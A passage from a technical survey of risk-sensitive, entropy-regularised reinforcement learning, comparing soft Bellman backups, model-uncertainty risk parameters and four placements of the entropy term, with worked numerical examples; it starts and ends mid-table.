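| Value of the action at β = 0 | −0.035 | −0.337 | −0.760 |
| Value of the action at β = −1 | −0.035 | −0.393 | −1.024 |
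| Extra charge for risk at β = −1 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Opponent's probability of the second state | 52% | 66% | 82% |

The risk penalty is the difference between the two values of the action. It arises only because the agent expects to act imperfectly in the second state, which creates a gap between the values of the two next states. For small τ, the gap is about τ log 2 and the penalty is roughly 0.06|β|τ², so doubling τ doubles the loss in the second state but quadruples the penalty. The opponent also responds to the gap, shifting the odds by 0.22 nats at τ = 4 but only 0.0006 nats at τ = 0.1.

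The gap comes partly from mistakes and partly from the penalty for moving away from the uniform reference. At τ = 0.1 the agent almost never chooses −4, and the soft value of −0.069 is the penalty. At τ = 4 the expected reward is −1.08 and the penalty makes up the other −0.44. The risk parameter acts on the sum of reward and penalty, so the agent is averse to states where it has to move away from the reference to choose well, even if it would succeed.

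Replacing the relative entropy with a plain entropy bonus would change the result of the example. The two differ by τ log n, where n is the number of actions, and this difference can be ignored only if every state has the same n. If the harmless state offered a single action, an entropy bonus would make the second state worth 1.25 at τ = 4, and the agent would treat landing there as a favorable outcome.

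In a single decision with a uniform reference, τ can't change which action the agent prefers, but it can over two steps because the Q-values then include the soft values of later states. Suppose the agent can avoid the gamble by taking a detour that subtracts 0.5 from its return. With β = 0, it prefers the gamble when τ = 1 and the detour when τ = 4.

If the detour costs 0.9, the risk-neutral agent prefers the gamble even at τ = 4, while the agent with β = −1 prefers the detour. But the probability of taking the detour only rises from 49% to 51%, because the high temperature that creates the risk also makes the agent less sensitive to it. Ortega and Braun's separate parameters for each node can avoid this. An agent that acts with little randomness now (τ = 0.05) but expects to act more randomly later (τ = 4) takes the detour 6% of the time at β = 0 and 92% of the time at β = −1.

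The unreliability need not last if the agent repeatedly solves the backup and adopts the resulting policy as its new reference, a procedure that Bhole and colleagues consider. The penalised objective is never better than the risk-sensitive objective without a policy penalty, and the two are equal at the reference policy, so each round leaves the objective without the policy penalty no worse. In the example at τ = 4, the probability of choosing −4 falls from 27% to 12% and then to 5% over three rounds, while the risk penalty at β = −1 falls from 0.26 to 0.07 and then to 0.01.

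### When a higher temperature reduces the risk

Adding 4 to both rewards in the second state gives the agent a choice there between 4 and 0. The other state is still worth 0. Reaching the second state is now good luck, and an unreliable agent gains less from it than a reliable one.

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the second state | 3.93 | 3.33 | 2.48 |
| Value of the action at β = 0 | 1.97 | 1.66 | 1.24 |
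| Value of the action at β = −1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Extra charge for risk at β = −1 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Raising τ lowers the soft value of any state where the actions differ in value. This widens the gap between the two possible outcomes and increases the risk penalty if that state is the worse outcome, but narrows the gap and reduces the penalty if it is the better one. Here, going from τ = 0.1 to τ = 4 lowers the value by 0.73 for the risk-neutral agent but by only 0.06 for the risk-averse agent with β = −1, which already gave the better outcome little weight. In the earlier example, the same change lowered the value more for the risk-averse agent than for the risk-neutral one, by 0.99 against 0.73.

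### Risk from the agent's own action

The backup applies β only to the transitions, not to the agent's random choice of action. In the original second state at τ = 4, the agent has a 27% chance of choosing the action that loses 4, but the state's value is −1.52 at every β. If a faulty machine caused the same loss with the same probability, an agent with β = −1 would value the situation at −2.74, although the expected reward is −1.08 in both cases.

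*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) removes this difference by taking the certainty equivalent of the total reward over whole trajectories, including the randomness in the agent's own action choices. With the same 27% chance of drawing the bad action, that criterion also gives −2.74. Ito and Kashima go further and put the log-probability of the action inside the risk measure. In the two-step backup, β does not apply to randomness from the policy, so a designer who wants β to cover a robot's motor errors has to model them in the transition probabilities P.

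## Risk over chance outcomes and risk over an uncertain model

The Bellman backup takes the transition probabilities P as given, but an agent that learns has to estimate them. It then faces aleatoric uncertainty, because it can't predict the next state with certainty even if its estimate of P is correct, and epistemic uncertainty, because that estimate may be wrong. Ashlag and colleagues use these terms to distinguish risk-averse methods, which deal with the randomness of the process, from robust methods, which deal with uncertainty about its parameters. A risk parameter can apply to either kind of uncertainty, but more data reduces only the epistemic kind, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns only if the parameter applies to that kind.

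### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin pays 1 on heads and −1 on tails, and its probability of heads is θ. For a known θ, the expected payoff is 2θ − 1 and the variance is 4θ(1 − θ). If the agent considers all values of θ equally likely, the law of total variance splits its uncertainty in two:

Var[X] = E[Var(X|θ)] + Var(E[X|θ]) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1

The first term is the variance due to chance, which would remain on average even if the agent knew θ. The second is due to model uncertainty and measures how much the expected payoff varies across the possible coins.

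Now the agent sees 50 heads and 50 tails. Its belief narrows around one half, and model uncertainty falls to 1/103, or about 0.01. The total is still 1, because the agent still thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the next flip, so the part due to chance rises from 0.67 to 0.99. That part was smaller before because the uniform belief allowed for a heavily biased coin, whose flips are fairly predictable.

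When β applies to outcomes, the agent computes the certainty equivalent of the payoff itself, using a 50% probability of heads. When β applies to the model instead, the agent computes the certainty equivalent of the expected payoff, 2θ − 1, over its belief about θ.

| | Before any flips | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from chance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Variance from model uncertainty | 0.33 | 0.01 |
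| Value with β = −1 on outcomes | −0.434 | −0.434 |
| Value with β = −1 on the model | −0.161 | −0.005 |
| Value with β = −400 on the model | −0.98 | −0.69 |

The penalty from applying β to the model shrinks with data, but slowly when |β| is large. After N evenly split flips, it is about |β|/(2N), provided N is much larger than |β|. At β = −400, it takes about 10,000 flips to bring the value up to −0.02. In the limit β → −∞, the penalty never shrinks and the value stays at −1, because the belief always gives some probability to coins that land tails almost every time.

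The rate at which pessimism shrinks also depends on the risk measure. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the conditional value at risk to the belief over models and prove that the resulting pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This pessimism scales with the standard deviation of the belief, whereas that of the certainty equivalent scales with the variance. For the coin, the average value over the worst 5% of models is −0.95 before any flips, about −0.20 after 100 and −0.02 after 10,000. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a quantile over models instead, and the value and the best policy also change with the belief.

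### A penalty for changing the belief

Grau-Moya and colleagues combine a β on the model with the usual penalty on the policy. For each state and action, their agent has a belief μ(θ|s,a), where θ is now a list of probabilities for the possible next states. The belief is a Bayesian posterior, but it can still be misleading if the prior was bad. They therefore let the agent plan with a different belief ψ, at a penalty of 1/|β| per nat of relative entropy between ψ and μ. The objective is

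max over π, ext over ψ of E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r_t − τ log(π/ρ) − (1/β) log(ψ/μ) ) ]

At each step, the expectation draws an action from π, a model from ψ and a next state from that model. The backup now has three steps:

Q_θ(s,a) = Σ_s′ P_θ(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log E_μ[exp(β Q_θ(s,a))]

V(s) = τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The risk parameter appears only in the second equation, after the first has averaged over next states. The objective therefore applies no risk penalty to chance outcomes within a model. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, a bet of 1,000 on it is worth 0 at every β. If the risk parameter applied to outcomes instead, the same bet would be worth about −999 at β = −1.

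The belief that attains the optimum is

ψ(θ|s,a) ∝ μ(θ|s,a) exp(β Q_θ(s,a))

For the unknown coin at β = −1, this tilt lowers the average probability of heads from 50% to 34% before the 100 flips, but only to 49.5% after them. An agent that applies β = −1 to outcomes plans as if heads had a probability of 12%, both before and after the flips.

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a single recursion:

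V(s) = τ log Σₐ ρ(a|s) (E_μ[exp(β Q_θ(s,a))])^(1/(βτ))

The exponent is the same as in the backup with risk over next states. (One line of the derivation in the paper equates the optimum over ψ with the average exponential, leaving out the logarithm and the factor 1/β, but the recursion itself is correct.)

### The iteration and its convergence

The algorithm starts with arbitrary values, applies the recursion to every state, and repeats this step until the values stop changing. It returns the final values and the policy and tilted belief that attain them.

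Grau-Moya and colleagues use two theorems to prove that this works. They first hold π and ψ fixed, so the backup adds a constant (the expected reward minus the penalties) to γ times an average of the next values. Each repetition multiplies the influence of the starting values by γ, so every pair of π and ψ has exactly one value function.

They then show that the optimal value function is the only solution of the full recursion. When β is positive, π and ψ both maximise, so an improvement in a single backup would also improve the long-run value, which is impossible for an optimal pair. When β is negative, ψ minimises. The order of moves, which can affect the result in games of this kind, doesn't matter here because the opponent picks ψ separately for each action, and its best choice is the same whatever probabilities the agent gives to the actions. With ψ fixed at that choice, only the maximisation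 over π remains.

The second theorem bounds how fast the values converge. Neither the soft maximum nor the certainty equivalent can enlarge the gap between two sets of values, so each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the values start at zero, the error after i passes is at most γⁱη/(1 − γ), where η is the largest absolute reward. This bound doesn't depend on τ or β. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, 66 passes guarantee an error below 0.01.

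### Four routes through a grid

To see what the parameters do, Grau-Moya and colleagues put an agent in a grid with walls, holes and a goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole, and returns to the start in both cases. Each step onto a regular tile gives a reward of −0.01. Other tiles, called "chance tiles", push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with probabilities it doesn't know. The reference policy and the belief about the chance tiles are uniform, and γ is 0.9.

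| | β = 400 | β = −400 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1/3 | broad lower corridor, with chance tiles | broad upper corridor |
| τ = 1/11 | narrow lower corridor, with two chance tiles | narrow upper corridor, without chance tiles |

The temperature determines how wide a corridor the agent chooses. At τ = 1/3 the agent often takes a random step, which is dangerous in the narrow corridors, so it takes a longer route. The risk parameter determines whether the agent relies on the chance tiles. An optimistic agent expects them to push it in a useful direction, and a pessimistic agent expects the opposite.

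The map makes this separation easy because it has a broad and a narrow corridor on each side. The values of β are also extreme for rewards between −1 and 1. At β = −400 the unknown coin was worth −0.98, close to its worst case, so the experiment mostly compares best-case with worst-case planning. Grau-Moya and colleagues also ran the policies in a friendly and an unfriendly version of the grid, where each chance tile pushes the agent in one direction 99.9% of the time. They show where the agents went in these runs but don't report average rewards.

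### Learning over 300 steps

In a second experiment, the agent learns by recording where it ends up each time it enters a chance tile, then updating its belief and planning again. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran this for 300 steps, first with τ = 1/12 and β at 0.2, 5 or 20, and then with β = 0.2 and τ at 1/5, 1/8 or 1/12.

Raising either parameter made the agent explore more, but a higher τ could also lower its long-run reward, because the agent keeps taking random actions even when it has nothing left to learn. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, for instance, an agent with a uniform reference takes the worse one 38% of the time at τ = 1/5 and 23% of the time at τ = 1/12, however much data it has. Optimism about the model faded as the agent gathered data. At β = 20, the unknown coin is worth 0.82 before any flips, but only about 0.10 after 50 heads and 50 tails.

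Grau-Moya and colleagues caution that a high β can make the agent persist with a bad policy. At the start of the learning runs, the agent with the lowest β did better than the more optimistic ones. The coin example shows how long an agent can persist. If the coin always lands tails, an agent with β = 0.2 values it below zero after the first flip, while an agent with β = 20 takes eight flips and one with β = 400 takes about 150.

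All of these learning runs used a positive β. A pessimistic agent becomes less cautious only by collecting data, but its caution can keep it from collecting that data. If it could decline the unknown coin, an agent with β = −1 and τ near zero would never flip it and so never learn that it was fair. A higher temperature helps. With a uniform reference policy, the agent flips the coin 4% of the time at τ = 0.05 and 42% at τ = 0.5.

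### Drawing a new model at every step

The objective redraws θ at every step, as if the coin were replaced after each flip. In most applications the model is unknown but fixed, so redrawing it can understate or overstate the risk.

Suppose the agent must commit to ten flips of the unknown coin, without discounting. At β = −1, flipping ten separately drawn coins once each is worth 10 × −0.161, or −1.6, because good and bad coins partly cancel out. Flipping a single coin ten times is worth −7.0, because if the coin is bad, all ten flips are bad. If the agent instead bets once on heads and once on tails with the same coin, its expected total is zero for every θ, so it faces no model uncertainty. Under the recursion, the two bets are still worth −0.32, because the opponent can tilt the first draw towards tails and the second towards heads.

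The advantage of redrawing the model is that a Bellman equation exists. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider risk measures applied once to the expected discounted return across models. They assume that the measure depends only on the distribution of that return and never falls when every return rises. They prove that, for a fixed model, only the worst case and the best case then satisfy a Bellman equation. If the model is redrawn, the plain average does too. The certainty equivalent with a finite β doesn't satisfy one in either case. Grau-Moya and colleagues get their recursion by using a nested criterion, which Benyamine and colleagues mention as an alternative, though it is harder to interpret.

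Even a risk-neutral planner is affected by whether an unknown probability is fixed or redrawn at each step. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability. With a uniform belief over that probability and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the expected discounted return is 1.39 if the probability is fixed and 1.33 if it is redrawn, because a high probability of continuing adds more to the return when it persists.

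As β goes to zero, Grau-Moya and colleagues' recursion reduces to planning with the average of the models. *EUBRL* (2025) calls this average model the mean MDP and contrasts it with full Bayesian planning, which makes the belief part of the state and is usually intractable. Planning with a fixed belief doesn't account for future learning, so it assigns no value to gathering information. In the 2016 experiments, exploration had to come from the temperature and the optimism.

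In *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020) keep the model fixed within each trajectory. They maximise the expected return averaged over models, while requiring the certainty equivalent of the expected return over models to stay above a threshold. Their objective has no penalty on the policy. They sample models from the posterior, simulate trajectories in each and adjust the policy by gradient steps, without using a Bellman equation.

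They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, where the dynamics are deterministic and so all the uncertainty was about the model. A method averse only to risk from chance outcomes had returns as variable as a risk-neutral agent's. Their method cut the variance by more than half with nearly the same average return. In an inventory problem with both kinds of uncertainty, the two methods performed similarly. The code for their actor-critic version separates the two kinds of risk less cleanly, because it applies the exponential to one-step prediction errors that also include chance variation.

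Russel and colleagues state that their policy needs no memory of the past because the entropic risk measure is consistent over time. That consistency requires the same β for chance outcomes and for the uncertain model, but their method averages over chance outcomes. If the model is fixed, past transitions are also evidence about it. An agent that is allowed to stop betting on the unknown coin should stop after a long run of tails, but a policy without memory can't do this.

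### Penalising both kinds of uncertainty

Applying the same β to both kinds of risk removes the distinction between them. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) prove in *RASR* that if the model is redrawn at every step, the certainty equivalent of the return depends only on the average model, so the width of the belief has no effect. This is why the coin with β on outcomes was worth −0.434 both before and after the 100 flips. An exponential utility averaged over models and outcomes is sensitive to both kinds of risk but doesn't distinguish between them, although *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as sensitive only to the randomness within the models.

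Keeping them apart takes two risk parameters, β_c for chance and β_m for the model. In the three-step backup, the plain average over next states becomes a certainty equivalent:

Q_θ(s,a) = (1/β_c) log E_{P_θ}[exp(β_c [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)])]

The second step uses β_m. When β_c is near zero, the method is the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, and when β_c = β_m, it reduces to applying a single β to the average model. With β_c = −1 and β_m = −5, the unknown coin is worth −0.67 before any flips and −0.44 after 100 flips. More data would bring its value to −0.43, which reflects the penalty for chance that remains however much data is collected.

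In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2025) develop this two-layer structure for coherent risk measures, a class that includes the conditional value at risk but not the certainty equivalent, which doesn't scale with the rewards. They derive a Bellman equation and prove that it has the usual contraction by γ. To motivate the two layers, they describe a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. Merging the two uncertainties gives the average income of the poorest 5% in a blend of the possible distributions. Keeping them separate lets the policymaker compute that average under each distribution and then average the worse half of the results. Their agent explores by taking a uniformly random action with a small probability, and its objective has no entropy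 term.

Whether penalising both kinds of risk is worthwhile depends on the problem. Hau and colleagues compared their method with one that applies the certainty equivalent only to model uncertainty and averages over chance outcomes. In a population-control problem, where model uncertainty was large but made little difference to the return, the model-only method was too cautious and scored −8,628, against −7,020 for theirs. In an inventory problem the scores were close, at 290 and 294. Both methods were scored on the risk measure that Hau and colleagues' method optimises, which favours their method.

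### Separating the two in soft actor-critic

In large problems the agent has no explicit belief over models. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks that all estimate the same Q-values, with their disagreement used as a measure of model uncertainty. *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adds an ensemble to soft actor-critic to decide how long buses should wait at stops. It uses ten networks and an entropy temperature of 0.6. The actor's objective subtracts twice the standard deviation of the ten estimates, while a separate term based on the size of the network weights was meant to account for chance. An earlier version of the paper had "disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks" in its title, but according to the revised version, the results don't identify the two risks statistically.

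The weight term was a penalty in the original theory, but the code adds it as a bonus, and the full method got less reward with the term than without it in all three training runs. Soft actor-critic usually trains its networks towards the lowest of their estimates to counteract overestimation. The clearest gain came from replacing the lowest of the ten estimates with their mean, which raised the reward in every run and moved the average error in the Q-values from −673 to +16. The lowest estimate equals the mean minus an amount that depends on how much the networks disagree, so using the lowest estimate already penalises disagreement, even when the objective has no risk parameter.

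## Entropy inside or outside the risk measure

An agent with a positive temperature chooses its actions at random, which adds to the uncertainty from chance outcomes and an uncertain model. Whether the risk parameter applies to this added randomness depends on where the entropy term is placed relative to the risk measure. The literature has at least four versions, which are easy to confuse because they coincide at β = 0. At other values of β, they can lead to different policies.

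Suppose the Q-values already include the risk adjustment for the next state, so that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]. With a plain entropy bonus in place of a reference policy, the agent maximises one of these quantities in each state:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise over π |
|---|---|
| Two-step | Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + τH(π) |
| Log-probability | (1/β) log Σₐ π(a) exp(β[Q(a) − τ log π(a)]) |
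| Shannon | (1/β) log Σₐ π(a) exp(βQ(a)) + τH(π) |
| Rényi | (1/β) log Σₐ π(a) exp(βQ(a)) + τH₁₊βτ(π) |

The state value V(s) is the maximum. The two-step objective is the backup that Bhole and colleagues derive. Ito and Kashima propose the log-probability and Rényi objectives. Enders and colleagues use the Shannon objective, named here after the ordinary entropy H. The Rényi entropy H₁₊βτ, defined below, generalises H.

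Enders and colleagues write their objective for a whole episode, as the certainty equivalent of the discounted sum of r + τH(π), so the entropy is inside the exponent. In the table it is outside because H(π) is fixed once the agent knows its current state, and adding a constant inside a certainty equivalent is the same as adding it outside. The entropy does carry risk at earlier steps, when the agent doesn't yet know which state it will reach. The same is true of the other three objectives, since V(s′) always contains the later entropy terms.

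### How the log-probability gets into the exponent

Ito and Kashima start from control as inference, which treats planning as a conditional probability problem. Each step gets a binary variable that equals 1, meaning "optimal", with probability exp(−cost). Conditioning on every variable being 1 gives a target distribution over trajectories, in which lower-cost trajectories are more probable. The agent then looks for the policy whose trajectory distribution is closest to this target.

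If relative entropy measures the distance, the result is ordinary risk-neutral control with an entropy bonus. Ito and Kashima use the Rényi divergence instead. For an order α, it is

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α)

and it approaches KL(p‖q) as α goes to 1. The divergence depends on the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so each step contributes π(a|s)/exp(−cost) to the ratio. With α = 1 + η, the divergence takes the average of this ratio raised to the power η, which puts η(cost + log π) in the exponent. Ito and Kashima's Theorem 2 states that minimising the divergence of order 1 + η is equivalent to optimising the log-probability objective with risk parameter η.

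An order above 1 puts extra weight on trajectories that the policy produces much more often than the target distribution does. These trajectories have high cost, so a positive η makes the agent risk-averse. When the objective is written with rewards instead of costs, η equals −β at temperature 1.

### The log-probability objective and the two-step backup agree

The log-probability objective and the two-step objective give the same policy and the same values whenever βτ is below 1, even though only the first applies the risk measure to the action draw. So in that range, a risk-averse agent acts no less randomly under the log-probability objective.

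The Gibbs policy is π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) − τ log π*(a) = τ log Z = V

for every action a, where V is the soft value. The quantity inside the exponent is therefore the same whichever action the agent draws, and the certainty equivalent of a constant is that constant at every β. With Q-values of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the agent takes the better action 73.1% of the time. If it draws that action, it gets 1 plus a log-probability bonus of 0.313. If it draws the worse one, it gets 0 plus a bonus of 1.313. Both add up to 1.313. The bonus works like insurance, paying more when the draw is bad.

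This shows that the Gibbs policy is worth V under the log-probability objective, but another policy might still be worth more. To rule that out, substitute Q(a) = V + τ log π*(a) into the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

(1/β) log Σₐ π(a) exp(β[Q(a) − τ log π(a)]) = V + (1/β) log Σₐ π(a)^(1−βτ) π*(a)^(βτ)

The last term is −τ times the Rényi divergence of order 1 − βτ, so the objective equals

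V − τ D₁₋βτ(π‖π*)

For comparison, the two-step objective equals V − τ KL(π‖π*), by the identity for the log of an average exponential.

We still need to show that the divergence is never negative. The sum above is the average under π of (π*/π)^(βτ), and the average of π*/π is at most 1. If βτ is between 0 and 1, the power function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the sum is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. If βτ is negative, the power function is convex and decreasing, so the sum is at least 1, but dividing its logarithm by a negative β again gives at most zero. The divergence is zero only if π = π*.

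The agreement extends to several steps by backward induction, because equal state values at one decision give equal Q-values at the previous decision. Replacing log π with log(π/ρ) throughout extends the proof to any reference policy ρ.

This is the general part of Ito and Kashima's Theorem 3. They fix the temperature at 1 in the main text but prove the result in an appendix for any temperature ε, provided that η > −1/ε (βτ < 1 in reward terms). Bhole and colleagues compare their two-step formulation with Ito and Kashima's only at the limit βτ = 1, although the two recursions are identical at every nonzero βτ below 1.

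The proof also explains why, in the earlier two-step problem, the criterion of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* gives −2.74 while the two-step backup gives −1.52. Adding the log-probability relative to the uniform reference inside that criterion changes its value to −1.52.

The two objectives have the same optimal policy and optimal value V, but they differ on other policies. With Q-values of 1 and 0, τ = 1 and β = −1, the uniform policy falls short of V by 0.12 under the two-step objective and by 0.24 under the log-probability objective. An agent whose network can't represent the Gibbs policy may therefore settle on different policies under the two objectives.

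### What goes wrong when βτ exceeds 1

A risk-averse agent always satisfies βτ < 1 because its β is negative. A strongly risk-seeking agent can have βτ ≥ 1, in which case the log-probability objective has no maximum.

With Q-values of 1 and 0, τ = 1 and β = 2, the objective becomes

½ log[e²/π(a₁) + 1/π(a₂)]

when both actions have positive probability. The Gibbs policy still gets 1.31. Lowering the probability of the worse action to one in a thousand raises the total to 3.46, and lowering it to one in a million raises it to 6.91. The agent is gambling on its own entropy bonus. An action with a probability of 0.001 brings a bonus of 6.9 on the rare occasions when the agent takes it, and a risk-seeking agent values that long shot far above its average.

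The entropy bonus for an action is −τ log π(a), which exponential utility turns into a factor of π(a)^(−βτ). Multiplying this by the action's probability π(a) gives π(a)^(1−βτ). At βτ = 1, every policy that uses all the actions gets the same total. If βτ is above 1, π(a)^(1−βτ) grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero. Jensen's inequality also reverses in this case for a single decision, making the Gibbs policy the worst of all policies that give every action a positive probability.

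This does not happen under the two-step objective, which takes a plain average of the bonus, because −π(a) log π(a) goes to zero as π(a) does. The theorem of Bhole and colleagues therefore requires only a positive τ and a nonzero β. In the example, the state's value is 1.31 at every β.

### The Shannon objective has a different optimum

Under the Shannon objective the agent receives the same entropy bonus whichever action it draws, so the bonus can't compensate for a bad draw. Let C be the certainty equivalent of Q under the policy:

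C = (1/β) log Σₐ π(a) exp(βQ(a))

Increasing π(a) slightly changes C at the rate exp(β(Q(a) − C))/β and changes τH(π) at the rate −τ(log π(a) + 1). At an optimum where every action has positive probability, the sum of the two rates must be the same for all actions, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one to another. Solving for log π(a) gives the first-order condition

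log π(a) = exp(β(Q(a) − C))/(βτ) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. As β goes to zero, the exponential divided by β becomes Q(a) plus a term that is the same for all actions, and the condition reduces to the Gibbs policy. At other values of β, C depends on π, so one has to solve for both together. The factor exp(β(Q(a) − C)) also appears in the policy gradient of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, where it replaces the ordinary Q-value.

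With Q-values of 1 and 0, τ = 1 and β = −1, write p for the probability of the better action. The condition becomes

log[p/(1 − p)] = 0.632/(1 − 0.632p)

and its solution is p ≈ 0.776, against 0.731 under the Gibbs policy. The risk-averse agent gives up some entropy to reduce the chance of drawing the worse action. A risk-seeking agent with β = 1 does the opposite and takes the better action only 68.7% of the time.

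Risk aversion can also make the agent more random. At β = −3 and τ = 5, the risk-averse agent takes the better action 53% of the time, compared with 55% under the Gibbs policy. At this high temperature, the agent takes the worse action nearly half the time. A very risk-averse agent values such a mixture at close to its worse outcome, so it gains little from making the better action slightly more likely.

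### Two peaks

The first-order condition identifies the best policy only if it has a single solution. This is guaranteed if the objective is concave in π, meaning it has no separate peaks with a dip between them.

For a positive β the Shannon objective is concave, because both the certainty equivalent and the entropy are. For a negative β the certainty equivalent is convex in π, so on its own it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of policies, where the agent always takes the same action. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) describes the corresponding property for cost minimisation, where many risk measures are concave in the probability distribution, which helps to establish that a non-randomised policy is optimal. The entropy term favours policies away from the corners, and the combined objective can have more than one peak.

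For two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, taking the second derivative shows that the objective is concave for all p when

sinh²(|β|Δ/2) ≤ |β|τ

and only then. Here sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, so the left side eventually grows exponentially in |β| while the right side grows in proportion to it. With Δ = 1 and τ = 1, concavity fails below β ≈ −2.47, and a second peak appears at about −2.6. At β = −3 the peaks are at p = 0.75 and p = 0.998, with values of 0.978 and 1.002. An agent that started from a uniform policy and improved it in small steps would stop at the lower one. The best policy changes abruptly at β ≈ −2.71, where the probability of the better action jumps from 78% to 99%, while the Gibbs policy stays at 73.1% throughout.

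How negative β must be before concavity fails depends on the Q-values. If they differ by 10 instead of 1, with τ still at 1, concavity already fails at β ≈ −0.04.

### How serious is the objection to the Shannon objective?

Enders and colleagues improve the policy by moving it towards the Gibbs policy, as in ordinary soft actor-critic, rather than by solving the first-order condition. They prove that this step never lowers the Q-values. Ito and Kashima object that the theoretical results hold only in almost risk-neutral cases, and they recommend their own two objectives instead.

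Enders and colleagues state this restriction in the proposition, which assumes that β is close to zero and the discount factor is close to one. The assumption about β lets them replace E[exp(βQ)] with exp(βE[Q]) when averaging over actions. This replacement ignores the risk from randomly drawing the action and turns the Shannon objective into the two-step objective, for which the Gibbs policy is optimal. They use the assumption about the discount factor for a separate approximation in their Bellman equation.

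Without the approximation, the improvement step can make the policy worse. In the example with β = −1, an agent that takes the better action 77.6% of the time scores 1.206 under the Shannon objective, and switching to the Gibbs policy lowers the score to 1.202. The loss is tiny because |β| times the difference between the Q-values is only 1. With Q-values of 10 and 0, τ = 5 and β = −1, the Gibbs policy takes the better action 88% of the time and scores 3.95, whereas always taking the better action scores 10. Whether β is "close to zero" depends on the spread of the Q-values, and in the second case β = −1 is too far from zero for the approximation to hold.

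The objection is correct about the proof, but it matters less for the policies that Enders and colleagues report, because in their main experiments they set the temperature to zero partway through training. Without an entropy term, the action with the highest Q-value maximizes both the Shannon and two-step objectives, so the position of the entropy affects only the earlier part of training. They also report that performance becomes less stable when |β| is large, and note that this fits the assumption behind their theory.

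### Replacing the Shannon entropy

The log-probability of a single drawn action isn't an entropy, and under a nonlinear risk measure one can't simply average it to get one. Ito and Kashima therefore look for an entropy that could go inside the risk measure and still give a Gibbs policy. Their answer is the Rényi entropy

H_α(π) = (1/(α(1 − α))) log Σₐ π(a)^α

with order α = 1 + βτ. It approaches the ordinary entropy as α goes to 1, and the factor 1/α in front is a convention that not all authors use.

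The proof relies on Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by separate sums of powers. For a positive β it gives

Σₐ π(a) π*(a)^(α−1) ≤ (Σₐ π(a)^α)^(1/α) · (Σₐ π*(a)^α)^((α−1)/α)

where π* is again the Gibbs policy. Up to a constant factor, the left side is the sum inside the certainty equivalent of the action draw. On the right, only the first factor depends on π, and after taking logarithms and dividing by β, the Rényi entropy bonus cancels it. What remains is an upper bound that is the same for every policy, and the Gibbs policy attains it. Ito and Kashima's Theorem 6 covers both signs of β, provided that the rewards have an upper limit, the sums or integrals involved are finite and βτ isn't −1.

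The state value that goes with this policy is

V = (τ/(1 + βτ)) log Σₐ exp((1 + βτ)Q(a)/τ)

The same equation holds under the two-step and log-probability objectives, but without the factor 1 + βτ. This factor is 1 − η in Ito and Kashima's notation, which uses costs and a temperature of 1. They correctly describe the optimal policies of their two objectives as having the same structure, but the policies can still differ because different state values lead to different Q-values at earlier steps.

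Suppose the agent chooses between two states and always reaches the one it chooses. The first offers actions worth 1 and 0, and the second offers two actions worth 0.6 each. With τ = 1, the soft values are 1.313 and 1.293, so an agent with the two-step or log-probability objective is more likely to choose the first state, at any β the objective allows. Under the Rényi objective with β = −0.5, the values are 1.948 and 1.986, so the agent is more likely to choose the second. In the first state it would still take the better action 73.1% of the time, but the value of that state includes a penalty for the risk of drawing the worse one.

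The factor also changes how the number of actions affects a state's value. If n actions are all worth q, the state is worth q + τ log n/(1 + βτ). At βτ = −0.5, the bonus for extra actions is twice as large as under the two-step objective. When βτ falls below −1, the bonus becomes negative and V becomes a soft minimum. Adding another equally good action then lowers the state's value, so an agent would avoid states with more actions. Subtracting the bonus that a uniform policy would receive removes this effect of n, but V remains a soft minimum.

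The table gives the result for Q-values of 1 and 0 at τ = 1 and β = −0.5, and shows which randomness the risk parameter applies to in each objective.

| Objective | Risk from the next state | Risk from the action draw | Better action chosen | State value | Condition for τ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | counted | not counted | 73.1% | 1.31 | none |
| Log-probability | counted | counted, but zero at the optimum | 73.1% | 1.31 | βτ < 1 |
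| Shannon | counted | counted | 75.4% | 1.26 | none, but several peaks are possible when β < 0 |
| Rényi | counted | counted; affects the value but not the form of the policy | 73.1% | 1.95 | βτ ≠ −1 |

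## When the two parameters become one

A single number can replace the two parameters, at least in part, in four situations, each with its own conditions. One is βτ = 1, where the log-probability objective gives the same value to every policy that uses all the actions, but the two-step backup is easier to solve than at any other value of βτ.

| Situation | Conditions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
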